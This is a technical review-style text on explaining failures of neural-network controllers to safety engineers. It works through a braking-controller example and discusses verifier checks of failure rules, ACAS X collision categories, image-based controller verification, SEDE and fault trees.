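On a chart of speed against gap, these failures fill a triangle with corners at (15, 30), (20, 10) and (20, 40). The triangle has an area of 75, and the full range of speeds and gaps has an area of 20 × 60 = 1,200. The lane offset makes no difference.

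A rule can misdescribe this triangle by including cases that are not failures or by missing some that are. Its precision is the share of matching cases that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that match it. The box "18 to 20 m/s, gap over 18 and up to 36 m" has an area of 2 × 18 = 36 and lies inside the triangle, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 36/75, or 48%. The rule "above 15 m/s whenever the car must brake" has an area of 175 and contains the whole triangle, so its coverage is 100% and its precision is 75/175, or 43%.

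| Description | Area | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 m/s, gap over 18 and up to 36 m | 36 | 100% | 48% |
| Four boxes, each 1 m/s wide | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Above 15 m/s, gap over 10 m, car must brake | 125 | 60% | 100% |
| Above 15 m/s, car must brake | 175 | 43% | 100% |
| Above 15 m/s, gap over 90 − 4v, car must brake | 75 | 100% | 100% |

The four boxes in the table cover speeds from 16 to 20 m/s. The box for 16 to 17 m/s contains gaps over 26 m and up to 32 m. No single box with full precision can cover more than half of the triangle, but nine boxes half as wide as those in the table would cover 90% of it. Each extra box makes the description more accurate but harder to remember.

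The last row is exact and still short, but an engineer might find examples easier to read: at 16 m/s the car fails to brake for gaps between 26 and 32 m, at 18 m/s between 18 and 36 m, and at 20 m/s between 10 and 40 m. A larger network may need thousands of such formulas, each with more inputs.

All these percentages weight every speed and gap equally, but on a road some occur more often than others. Suppose the car meets each closing speed between 15 and 18 m/s four times as often as each speed above 18 m/s. The failures below 18 m/s, which have an area of 27, then count four times as much, and the coverage of the first box falls to 36/(48 + 4 × 27), or 23%. For a hazard analysis, an engineer should weight the cases by how often they occur, if that data is available.

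### Merging regions and fitting boxes

A verifier lists some regions separately for reasons that don't matter to the engineer. If it had split the braking problem at 17.5 m/s, it would have reported two pieces of the triangle, and a tool could join them to recover the exact triangle. Joining is harder when the pieces don't form a simple shape, because a simple shape that covers them all may also cover states that aren't failures. For example, the smallest box around the triangle runs from 15 to 20 m/s and from 10 to 40 m, and only half of it is failures.

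*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes RF-ProVe, a tool that ignores the regions and instead learns boxes from samples. It draws 20,000 random inputs, runs the network on each, and trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs that produce a chosen output from the rest. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is the speed above 18 m/s?", so the inputs that reach the same leaf form a box. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled input produced the chosen output.

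A box may look pure only because few samples fell into it. RF-ProVe therefore makes sure that it has seen at least

n = ln δ / ln R

samples from each box, and discards the box if any of them is wrong. If less than a share R of the box were right, n random samples would all be right with a probability below Rⁿ, which equals δ. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this takes 1,379 samples. Without the check, the error on two of the three control tasks rose from 0.3% to about 3.5%, and one of them needed 190 boxes instead of 42.

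The table compares RF-ProVe with an exact method and PREMAP, an earlier tool that proves each of its boxes correct. The boxes describe where a network chooses a particular action, but the same procedure would work for failures.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% |
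| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Dubins rejoin (formation flight) | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% |

In the collision-avoidance task, giving up the last tenth of the coverage reduced the description from 131 pieces to 15, which an engineer could plausibly read. In the formation-flight task, 136 boxes are a large improvement on 1,002, but still too many for a person to read. Marzari and colleagues argue that compact regions are easier to interpret, but they measured compactness by counting boxes and did not ask anyone to interpret them. They leave out image networks, whose inputs lack the meaning that would make a box informative.

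Random sampling can also miss rare failures. In the braking example, about 1,250 of 20,000 random inputs would be failures, which is plenty. If failures filled only a millionth of the input space, a sample of that size would probably contain none. One remedy is to sample where failures are likely. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, estimates the border between passing and failing tests, generates new tests close to it, and learns decision rules from the results. A verifier's counterexamples could serve as starting points for this kind of sampling.

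### Checking a candidate rule with the verifier

A network verifier can test a rule with the two checks that Vick and colleagues use for traces, whether the rule comes from samples, an algorithm or an engineer's guess.

To check a rule's precision, the verifier searches for an input that matches the rule but meets the requirement. For the box from 18 to 20 m/s, it proves that no such input exists. For "above 15 m/s whenever the car must brake", it finds one, such as 16 m/s and 20 m, where the score is 6 and the car brakes.

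To check coverage, the verifier searches for a violation that does not match the rule. For the box, it returns a case such as 17 m/s and 30 m, where the score is −8. For the broader rule, it only has to search speeds up to 15 m/s, and it proves that they contain no violation.

The coverage proof is especially valuable because it does not require a complete list of the failing regions. Producing that list exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and the exact method in the table above took almost two hours on a small network. Proving that no failure lies outside a rule can be much easier, particularly if the rule leaves a wide margin.

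Proofs also catch errors that samples miss. If the box started at 17.9 instead of 18 m/s, it would contain two slivers, together 0.08% of its area, in which the controller behaves correctly. A check with 1,379 random samples would accept this box about one time in three, which is within its error tolerance of 0.5%, but a verifier would find a case such as 17.9 m/s and 18.2 m, where the car brakes.

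A verifier returns only yes or no, so it can show that a rule's precision is below 100% but not that it is 43%. Estimating the percentage still requires sampling. Coverage is also awkward to check when a description has many boxes. An input lies outside a box if it is beyond any one of its sides, and network verifiers usually need a separate query for each combination of sides, one from each box. Four boxes with four sides each give up to 256 combinations, although many are empty. If the verifier runs out of time, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

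### Categories of near mid-air collisions

A box describes single decisions. To describe whole runs, a rule has to refer to the order and timing of events. The best-known example comes from work on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb or descend. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it, researchers used simulation to search for its failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the search method, which looks for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

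In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) then sorted the results. They had 10,000 simulated encounters, of which 863 ended in a near collision. The data for each encounter included 77 quantities, recorded once a second for 50 seconds.

Their method learns a decision tree in which every question is a temporal-logic formula, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". A grammar specifies which formulas are allowed, so that a climb rate, for example, is only compared with plausible climb rates. At each branch, a genetic algorithm generates many formulas and combines the better ones. It scores each formula by how cleanly it separates near collisions from safe encounters, with a penalty for length. Each leaf of the finished tree is a category, described by the answers on the path to it. A simple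 dictionary is used to translate the formulas into English.

One such tree had 16 categories, six of which were near collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of these:

- In category 1, the aircraft keep their vertical distance until one of them suddenly climbs or descends towards the other, in one case five seconds before the near collision. Pilots take about five seconds to respond, so it is unlikely that any reasonable system could prevent this. Fortunately, real pilots rarely fly like that.
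- In category 5, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and seem to be moving apart. The system withholds its advice to avoid an unnecessary alert, and then the aircraft turn back towards each other.
- In category 6, the aircraft cross in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilot has responded to it. Following the advice then brings them closer together, and the correction comes too late.

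These categories call for different responses. The encounters in category 1 are hardly the system's fault, those in category 5 result from a deliberate compromise between safety and false alarms, and in category 6 the advice itself causes harm. A list of 863 encounters would not have made these differences visible. The tree produced the groups and their formulas, but the explanations for why each group fails seem to come from the researchers, who knew about response delays and withheld alerts.

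The trees classified 95.9% of unseen encounters correctly, but always predicting "no collision" would be right 91.4% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report a precision of 86% and a coverage of 91%, averaged over near collisions and safe encounters. For near collisions alone, these figures imply a precision of roughly 72% and a coverage of roughly 84%, so about one near collision in six fell outside the categories meant to describe them.

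The researchers passed their results to the ACAS X development team to help it understand the near collisions, assess the risk and improve the system. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than most explanation methods have, since working engineers received the categories during a real safety project. However, neither paper reports a design change that resulted from a category or tests whether the engineers understood the failures better than they would have from the plots alone. The method has continued beyond the project in AdaStress, an open-source package listed by NASA that combines the stress testing with these decision trees.

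### Searching for the description directly

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for a description of failures instead of collecting failures first. They write the description in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical comparisons and time intervals to temporal logic. The algorithm generates a formula, simulates runs that satisfy it, and selects for formulas whose runs end in a crash and are likely to occur. They test a simulated self-driving car that turns left across traffic or approaches a pedestrian crossing.

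| Scenario | Description found | Matching runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, oncoming car at 10 m/s | It accelerates hard for the first 0.36 s | 97% |
| Left turn, oncoming car at 20 m/s | It switches its turn signal at the start but drives straight on | 99% |
| Left turn, oncoming car at 29 m/s | It signals or brakes hard in the first 0.36 s | 16% |
| Pedestrian crossing | The pedestrian keeps one exact acceleration throughout | 100% |

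The turn-signal rule is a good explanation because it is one sentence long, almost every run that matches it crashes, and it identifies the car's mistake, trusting the signal. The pedestrian rule has even higher precision but is much less useful, because it fixes the acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other. Practically no real pedestrian will match these numbers, so the rule describes little more than a single counterexample. Rewarding precision and likelihood did not prevent this, and Corso and Kochenderfer leave good coverage to future work.

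More recent work builds rules from relations that people in the field already use. *World2Rules* (2026) learns 15 rules about aircraft collisions from 300 violation reports. Under one rule, two aircraft may collide if one is crossing a runway on which the other is landing. The rules correspond to recognised categories of runway incursion, which should make them easier to connect to an existing hazard analysis. However, somebody has to define relations such as "is landing on" beforehand, and no rule will cover a failure that these relations cannot express.

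### Which error is worse in a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, missing failures is usually worse than including false alarms. If engineers disable the braking controller only in the box from 18 to 20 m/s, more than half of its failures remain. A car at 17 m/s and 30 m still doesn't brake, but the safety case now wrongly lists the problem as under control.

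The broader rule avoids this, and its low precision may do little harm if the response to a false alarm is harmless. Suppose a conventional system takes over and brakes whenever the closing speed is above 15 m/s and the two-second rule requires braking. In 57% of these cases the network would have braked anyway, so the override changes nothing. A cruder rule that brakes at every speed above 15 m/s would also have full coverage, but it would stop the car for obstacles 60 m away and could cause rear-end collisions.

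Aliashrafi Jodat measures two kinds of error separately: passing tests that a model predicts will fail, and failing tests that it predicts will pass. A single accuracy figure hides the difference, especially when failures are rare.

Developers looking for the cause are better served by the smaller box, because every test case from it shows the fault, whereas the car behaves correctly in more than half of the cases from the broader rule. It therefore makes sense to give engineers both descriptions, with proofs that the controller always fails inside the box and never fails outside the broader rule. Even without the exact triangle, they would know that the controller fails in 3% to 15% of all combinations of speed and gap. With realistic weights for how often each combination occurs, the same two rules would give lower and upper limits for the likelihood in the fault tree.

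## Explaining failures of controllers that work from camera images

The rules for the braking controller are readable because they refer to speed and gap, which engineers already use in a hazard analysis. Many controllers, however, get the gap from a camera. Suppose a perception network in the braking car estimates the gap from a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image, and the score uses this estimate in place of d. The inputs are then the speed and 1,024 brightness values. A verifier can still search these inputs for violations, but the same pixel may show road in one image and the obstacle in the next, so a range of values for that pixel doesn't describe any situation on the road.

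### What a minimal set of pixels shows

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes abductive explanations for images with one verifier query per pixel. Each explanation is a set of pixels. If those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε, the network's output changes by at most δ. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations averaged 181 pixels and took about three minutes each. For traffic signs, they averaged 357 pixels and took 14 minutes each, even though ε was only 0.5%.

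One of their networks estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using images of 27 × 54 pixels. The explanations mark the centreline, a more distant line and, in some images, a dark area at the bottom where the absence of a centreline affects the estimate. From these, an engineer can see that the estimate depends on the painted lines and not, for example, on a shadow beside them. But in one image the aircraft was 1.75 m from the centreline and the network estimated 1.55 m. The marked pixels explain the estimate but not the 0.2 m error, and they don't show when the error will recur.

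The guarantee is also easy to overestimate. The proof only covers images in which the marked pixels keep their exact values, and a change in the weather affects all pixels. It therefore doesn't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the taxiing estimates should survive modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by the weather.

In the braking example, a pixel explanation can lead an engineer to suspect the wrong component. Suppose the speed is 18 m/s, the gap is 24 m, and the perception network estimates the gap perfectly. The score is still −6 and the car doesn't brake. The explanation would contain the speed and some pixels around the obstacle, so an engineer might well suspect the camera, although the fault is in how the score treats high speeds. To check this, the engineer can replace the estimate with the true gap. If the failure remains, as it does here, perception did not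 cause it.

Now suppose the network overestimates gaps by 30% when the sun is low. At 10 m/s with a true gap of 16 m, it estimates 20.8 m. The score is −0.8, so the car doesn't brake, even though the obstacle is 1.6 seconds away. With the true gap the score would be 4 and the car would brake, so this time the error is in perception. The pixel explanation may look much the same as before. It can't include "low sun", because that condition isn't located at any particular pixel.

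### Counterexamples that look like noise

There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible grey images of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and nearly all of them look like random noise. If a requirement covers all images, the verifier can return any image that violates it, and this will usually be noise. Restricting the search to small changes to one given picture avoids the noise, but the result then applies only to that picture.

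*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) allows a requirement to contain other networks. An engineer can then write "if network g detects a stop sign, the controller f must slow down" without defining a stop sign in pixels. A counterexample here is an image in which g detects a stop sign but f does not slow down, and someone has to look at the image to see which network is wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training g and f on different data to make shared mistakes less likely.

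The same approach can keep counterexamples close to realistic images. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. If g is an autoencoder and P is the original requirement, the new requirement is

d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε → P(x, f(x)),

where d is the largest difference at any pixel. The verifier now has to find a violation that the autoencoder can reconstruct to within ε.

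Xie and colleagues compared the two versions on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The requirement was that a network have a certain minimum confidence whenever it recognises a digit. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers could not identify any that resembled the original images. They found the counterexamples produced with the autoencoder much more meaningful, but they show only two and judged them themselves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that engineers would understand these images better, although the difference from noise is large. Both networks were also tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 neurons.

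The verifier guarantees that the counterexample violates P and that the autoencoder reconstructs it well. It does not guarantee that a camera could record the image, because an autoencoder may also reconstruct some unrealistic images well, and a verifier that searches all images can find them. Even when the counterexample is realistic, the engineer has to work out from the image alone what is unusual about it.

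### A learned model of the camera

Engineers can get named variables back by putting a model of the camera in front of the controller. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generator, a network that produces an image from a few numbers, for a taxiing aircraft. A second network learned to distinguish its images from those in the training data, while the generator learned to fool it. The generator and the controller together form one network:

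(p, θ, z₁, z₂) → image → steering angle

Here p is the aircraft's sideways position, θ is its heading error, and z₁ and z₂ cover other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The combined network has 4 inputs, while the controller alone takes 128 pixels. An engineer can now ask at which heading the decision changes, just as for a controller without a camera.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The proof failed for states near the runway's edge in which the aircraft points away from the centre. They suspect that the aircraft has too little time to turn there, but they have not confirmed that it would leave the runway.

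*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the method required large simplifications. It used 8 × 16 grey images instead of the original 200 × 360 colour images, and a smaller network had to imitate the first generator. The variables z₁ and z₂ have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't interpret a counterexample that depends on z₁ = 0.7. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) labels points in a similar space of eight variables with the action the controller should take, but an engineer can't tell from the label what the road looks like.

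*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) offers a more readable solution, a camera model whose only additional input is a physical quantity, the altitude of the sun. The paper tests it on an emergency braking system that reads 32 × 32-pixel colour images. A counterexample now consists of a distance, a speed and a sun altitude, which for the invented failure above might be 16 m, 10 m/s and 5°. A search for a contrast would show that the car brakes at the same distance and speed when the sun is higher, which an engineer can understand immediately.

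Of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 safe and found crashes in 3,498. The other 1,825 are undecided, mostly because the analysis hasn't reached them yet. Most of the crashes happen because the car can't brake hard enough, not because of the camera. The model's car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so at 20 m/s it needs about 25 m to stop, whatever the controller does. A crash is unavoidable from roughly 32% of all starting states, and crashes were found in 35% of the cells. Before explaining any of these crashes, an engineer should remove those that no controller could have prevented.

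The camera model can also produce spurious counterexamples because it allows the sun's altitude to take a new value at every step, 20 times a second. This makes a proof stronger, but a crash that occurs only if the sun jumps between the horizon and the zenith can't happen in reality. Repeating the run with the sun's altitude fixed would show that the crash depends on these jumps.

Another limitation is that Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original benchmark's perception network with a simpler one, because the original type is hard to verify. Within 10 hours of GPU time, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with one of the original type and size. The larger network was more accurate, however, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. An explanation of the simpler network's mistakes may not apply to the larger one.

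### Searching a simulator's settings

A detailed simulator produces more realistic images than a small generator. It is far too complex for a network verifier, but engineers can still search its settings for failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this for an experimental system developed by Boeing. They described runway scenarios in a language for specifying random scenes and ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane. An automatic search then found environment conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Engineers can read these conditions directly because people defined the settings.

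Searches of this kind can miss rare failures. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, cover the starting states more systematically. For a taxiing controller, they chose 101 values each for the sideways position, the position along the runway and the heading, which gives about a million states. X-Plane drew the camera image for each state, and the controller's response to it gave the steering command. From these commands, they computed for each starting state x

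V(x, t) = min l(ζₓ(τ)) over all times τ from t to T,

where ζₓ(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ and l is its distance to the edge of the runway, which is negative outside. If V is zero or less, the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. The result is a numerical approximation, so it guarantees nothing about states between the grid points.

They then repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. If a state is unsafe only with the camera, the failure is due to perception. This is the same test as putting the true gap into the braking score, but applied to whole runs. Many of these failures were near the edges of the runway, where the proof of Katz and colleagues also failed. When an aircraft near the edge points away from the centre, the image shows little of the runway and the network's estimates are badly wrong. A lack of time to turn can't fully explain these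 failures, because an aircraft with perfect estimates would have stayed on the runway.

The method found the unsafe states automatically, but the researchers had to work out the reason for the failures by comparing a map of the network's errors with the images. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) extends the approach to different weather and lighting, but leaves explaining failures in words to future work.

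### From real failing images to rules

All these searches start with simulated or generated scenes, but engineers often start with real photographs on which a network failed and have no record of the conditions. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) present SEDE, a method that turns such photographs into rules about a simulator's settings. They developed it with IEE Sensing, which makes sensors for car interiors. SEDE works in four steps.

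SEDE clusters failing photographs on the assumption that failures with the same cause should activate the network in similar ways, even if the backgrounds differ. For each photograph, it uses an existing technique to trace the output back through the network and calculate how much each neuron contributed. The resulting table of numbers is called a heatmap. SEDE measures the distance between two photographs by the difference between their heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It stops merging at the point where having more clusters would not make them much more uniform, and it uses the network layer that gives the most uniform clusters.

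**Generating simulator images.** Each cluster has a central photograph and a radius, which is the distance from the centre to the farthest member. A simulator image belongs to the cluster if

distance to the centre / radius ≤ 1.

For each cluster, SEDE runs three genetic searches over the simulator's settings. The first finds up to 25 varied images that belong to the cluster. The second takes each of these images and looks for a similar one on which the network fails. The third takes each failing image and looks for a close neighbour on which the network is right. These pairs show where the border between failing and passing images lies.

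An algorithm called PART learns if-then rules that separate the failing images from the passing ones. In one example, the simplified rules are that the network fails if the head is turned to one side by more than about 50°, or by between 13° and 50° while tilted by more than 60°. PART leaves out any setting that has the same range in both groups. For instance, if everyone in the cluster is looking up, the rules leave this out because the passing neighbours are looking up too. SEDE therefore adds the range of each omitted setting among the failing images, because a safety engineer needs to know the whole situation in which the rule applies.

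**Retraining.** SEDE generates new images that match the rules and trains the network further on them.

Fahmy and colleagues tested three networks used as building blocks for systems that monitor a driver. Two classify the pose of the head and one locates 27 points on the face. The simpler simulator has 13 settings and takes 20 seconds per image, while the more realistic one has 23 settings and takes 100 seconds. The three searches took about 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more realistic one. To test the rules, the researchers generated 500 images for each rule and measured its precision, at least within the simulator, as the share of those images on which the network failed.

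| | Head pose, simpler simulator | Head pose, realistic simulator | Facial points, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a rule | 7 of 10 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Failures among random images | 13% | 15% | 57% |
| Failures among images matching a rule, average | 50% | 51% | 74% |
| Range across the rules | 20–94% | 33–66% | 61–98% |
| Accuracy on real photographs before retraining | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
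| Accuracy on real photographs after retraining | 56.2% | 69.7% | 86.1% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, failures were significantly more common among images that matched the rule than among random images. The best rules are precise enough for a hazard analysis, since an engineer can estimate how often a driver's head is in the position they describe. The weakest rule is much less useful, because the network is right in four out of five cases that match it. For five clusters, SEDE found no suitable images and therefore no rule. In one of these, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

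None of the four steps has a formal guarantee. Similar heatmaps don't prove a common cause, a genetic search can miss images, and PART only fits the images that the search has found. But the simulator's settings determine the correct head pose for each image, so engineers can be certain whether the network's answer for that image is wrong. A network verifier could prove a rule only if a learned camera model, like that of Akinwande and colleagues, replaced the simulator.

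The tests also leave practical questions open. The real photographs for head pose came from two people, one for training and one for testing, so some clusters may reflect the features of a single face. The networks don't control a car, so "failure" here means a wrong answer, not an accident. Fahmy and colleagues did not ask any engineers to interpret the rules.

### Failures with names people already use

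An engineer may also want failure categories that no simulator setting represents. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups image sequences from collisions, including those of a camera-guided robot driving through simulated offices. The groups have names such as "thin protruding objects", "uniform or featureless surfaces" and "narrow gap misjudgments". Several of the failures, including collisions with glass doors, match types that researchers had identified by hand. This suggests that the groups are meaningful, but they may not cover all failures, and a group's name may not describe the actual cause.

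Failures can also have little to do with what the image shows. The drone controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) learned from about 5.5 million recorded frames of an expert controller. Its typical error on new recordings was only 0.02 m/s, but it completed none of 60 missions in a simulator. To find out why, *Aero-VPA* replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the previous speed command changed the new command by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s. The network had learned to repeat its last command. This works well on recordings because the expert's commands change little from one frame to the next, but in flight it left the drone's drift uncorrected.

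Here, a simple test that treated the entire image as one named input revealed the cause, and an explanation in terms of pixels would have wasted time. It makes sense to try this test before analyzing pixels, particularly if the controller has other inputs that it could use as a shortcut.

The timing of images also matters. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests robot controllers with named camera faults: images that arrive late, a frozen image and a replay of older images. Each fault affects one of the robot's two cameras while the other stays up to date, which shows how much the controller depends on each. Engineers can enter faults like these directly into a failure mode and effects analysis. In the braking example, an image that was accurate when taken but is half a second old at 18 m/s shows a gap 9 m too large, so the car would brake at 9 m instead of 18 m.

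### Whether the explanation applies to the real camera

Generators and simulators explain failures in artificial images, but the engineer is responsible for a car with a real camera. Chakraborty and Bansal note that failures found with a learned camera model are only as accurate as the model. Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and they trained it on simulated images. Fahmy and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between simulated and real images. Simulated images were harder for their facial-point network, which was right on 43% of them and 80% of real photographs. They were easier for the head-pose networks, which were right on over 85% of simulated images and about 51% of real photographs.

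To measure how closely an image generator matches its training images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each one. This exposed a generator that left out large parts of the dashed centreline, and they replaced it with a better one. But the check can't detect conditions missing from the training images, which themselves came from a flight simulator. A small difference in pixels can also have a large effect on the controller, so engineers should compare the controller's responses to real and generated images too.

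A stronger reply tests whether the explanation helps with real images. Retraining on images that match SEDE's rules improved accuracy on real photographs by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Retraining on the same number of random simulator images made two networks less accurate and improved the third by only 4.5 points. The comparison somewhat favors SEDE, because its rules came from failures in the same set of photographs used to measure the improvement. But SEDE also did 6 to 10 points better than an older method that selected random simulator images close to the same clusters. The rules therefore seem to capture something about the real failures, though their exact limits, such as 50°, may differ for a real camera.

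Named variables also let engineers check an explanation on a real road, where they couldn't set 181 pixels to particular values. For example, an engineer can park the car 16 m from an obstacle when the sun is low, record images from the camera, and feed them to the controller together with a speed of 10 m/s, so the car doesn't have to move. If the controller fails to brake, low sun belongs in the hazard analysis. If it brakes every time, the simulated failure may be spurious, and the engineer should compare the recordings with the simulator's images before relying on the simulator's other results for low sun.

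## Putting the explanation into the engineer's own terms

By this point an engineer may have four results, shown here for the braking controller: a confirmed counterexample (18, 24, 0.3), the inputs that mattered {v, d}, the controller decision to investigate (the missed braking at 24 m) and a rule for when the failure recurs (90 − 4v < d ≤ 2v). These results are correct, but most are still in the tools' notation. Safety engineers work with block diagrams, fault trees and written reports, and can only use the results once they are in one of these forms.

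### Forms of explanation and their readers

Most researchers who explain model-checking counterexamples draw pictures. Of the 116 publications that Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 47% use graphics, 30% a shortened or otherwise modified trace, 15% text and 4% tables. The remaining 4% combine graphics with tables. The review's advice on which form to use depends on what the reader knows:

| Reader | Suggested form |
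|---|---|
| Expert in both formal methods and the application | A trace or table, close to the model checker's own output |
| Application expert with limited knowledge of formal methods | A familiar notation, such as fault trees for safety engineers, block diagrams for system engineers or source code for programmers |
| Application expert without such knowledge | Sentences in structured English that use the field's own vocabulary, ideally with the error marked in the design |

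The advice is plausible, but little evidence supports it, since only six of the 97 publications that evaluated their method included a user study. Researchers also disagree. One group found a table much more readable than NuSMV's raw output, while another considered tables hard to read. A railway project explained its counterexamples in text rather than animation because viewers would see two trains on the same stretch of track and mistake that for the error.

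Of the 81 publications that turn the counterexample into graphics, text or tables, 34 do not refer back to the original design. An engineer could understand such an explanation and still not know where in the design to look.

### Playing the trace back in the engineer's own diagram

Control engineers often design systems as function block diagrams, in which each block computes outputs from its inputs and lines carry signals between blocks. MODCHK, a graphical front end for NuSMV that the Finnish nuclear industry has used, animates the counterexample on the diagram. The engineer can step forwards and backwards and read the value of every signal at each step, without having to carry unchanged values forward from earlier states. But the engineer still has to work out which signals caused the violation.

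*Oeritte* (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that helps with this. The tool first marks the values in the trace that made the requirement false. When the engineer clicks on one of them, it traces that value backwards through the diagram. At each block, it keeps only the inputs that were enough to determine the output. If an AND block outputs "false" because one input is false, the tool follows that input and ignores the other. At a delay block, it continues with the previous time step. It colours the lines it followed and labels each connection point with the time steps at which the value mattered.

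The test case was a model of a nuclear plant's protection system with 32 blocks. The violated requirement was that an operator's manual reset must cancel the command that lowers the control rods, provided that a safety criterion allows it. The trace had only three steps, but with 375 variables it contained more than 1,100 values. Oeritte's highlighting showed that the command at the last step did not depend on the reset at that step. The researchers then worked out that a memory block had locked in its active state. An earlier reset, made before the criterion was met, had contributed to this, and the later reset could not release the block. The tool greatly shortened the search, but experts did the final reasoning, and it is unclear whether a plant engineer would have reached the same conclusion.

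Oeritte requires deterministic blocks with Boolean or integer values and a definition of how each block computes its output. In a diagram of the braking car, the sensors feed the network, the network feeds a block that tests whether the score is at least 0, and this block sends the brake command. Tracing the missing command backwards leads to the score of −6 and then to the edge of the network, whose internal signals are not readable.

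Drawing the inside of the network as blocks too would not help an engineer much, although it is possible because the network consists of sums, products and maxima. A false input can determine the output of an AND block by itself, but a sum depends on all of its terms, so Oeritte's definition of a cause would include every term. In a trained network, almost every input has some effect on almost every node, so the tool would colour nearly the whole diagram.

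It makes more sense to treat the network as a single block and let the verifier supply the missing rule. Oeritte looks for minimal sets of inputs that fix a block's output, and a minimal abductive explanation is such a set for a network. Oeritte could then highlight the lines for speed and gap, leave out the lane offset, and continue back into the sensors. It also highlights every minimal set if there are several, so in the earlier example with two gap sensors it would mark both, and the engineer would not think that one of them played no part.

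### Drawing the failure as a fault tree

Seven of the publications in the review produce fault trees, including Leitner-Fischer and Leue's work on airbags and railway crossings. To build a fault tree, a tool needs named events and the combinations of them that lead to the hazard. Causality checking can compute these combinations for a finite model. The tool also needs probabilities if the tree is to give the hazard's likelihood.

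A neural controller with continuous inputs supplies none of this directly. However, a rule that describes many counterexamples can provide the events. With the box from 18 to 20 m/s, the braking failure fits into a small tree:

```
Car hits obstacle
 OR
 ├─ Car brakes on time but cannot stop
 └─ AND
     ├─ Car does not brake when the two-second rule requires it
     │   OR
     │   ├─ Gap sensor reports too large a gap
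     │   └─ Controller withholds the brake command
     │       AND
     │       ├─ Closing speed is 18 to 20 m/s
     │       └─ Gap is over 18 m and up to 36 m
     └─ Later braking does not stop the car
```

The two events at the bottom describe a situation in which no component has failed. A safety engineer used to listing component faults might overlook such a branch, which is a good reason to draw it.

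Engineers usually multiply the probabilities below an AND, which is correct only if the events are independent. If all speeds and gaps are equally likely, the closing speed is in the box's range 10% of the time and the gap 30% of the time. The product, 3%, matches the box's share of all cases. Multiplying gives the wrong answer if the exact rule is split into separate events. Suppose the engineer enters "closing speed above 15 m/s" (25%) and "gap over 90 − 4v and up to 2v" (6.25%). The product is about 1.6%, but the controller fails in 6.25% of cases, because the second event can only happen together with the first. The engineer should therefore enter the exact rule as a single event. On a real road, speed and gap probably depend on each other, so even the box needs to be checked against driving data.

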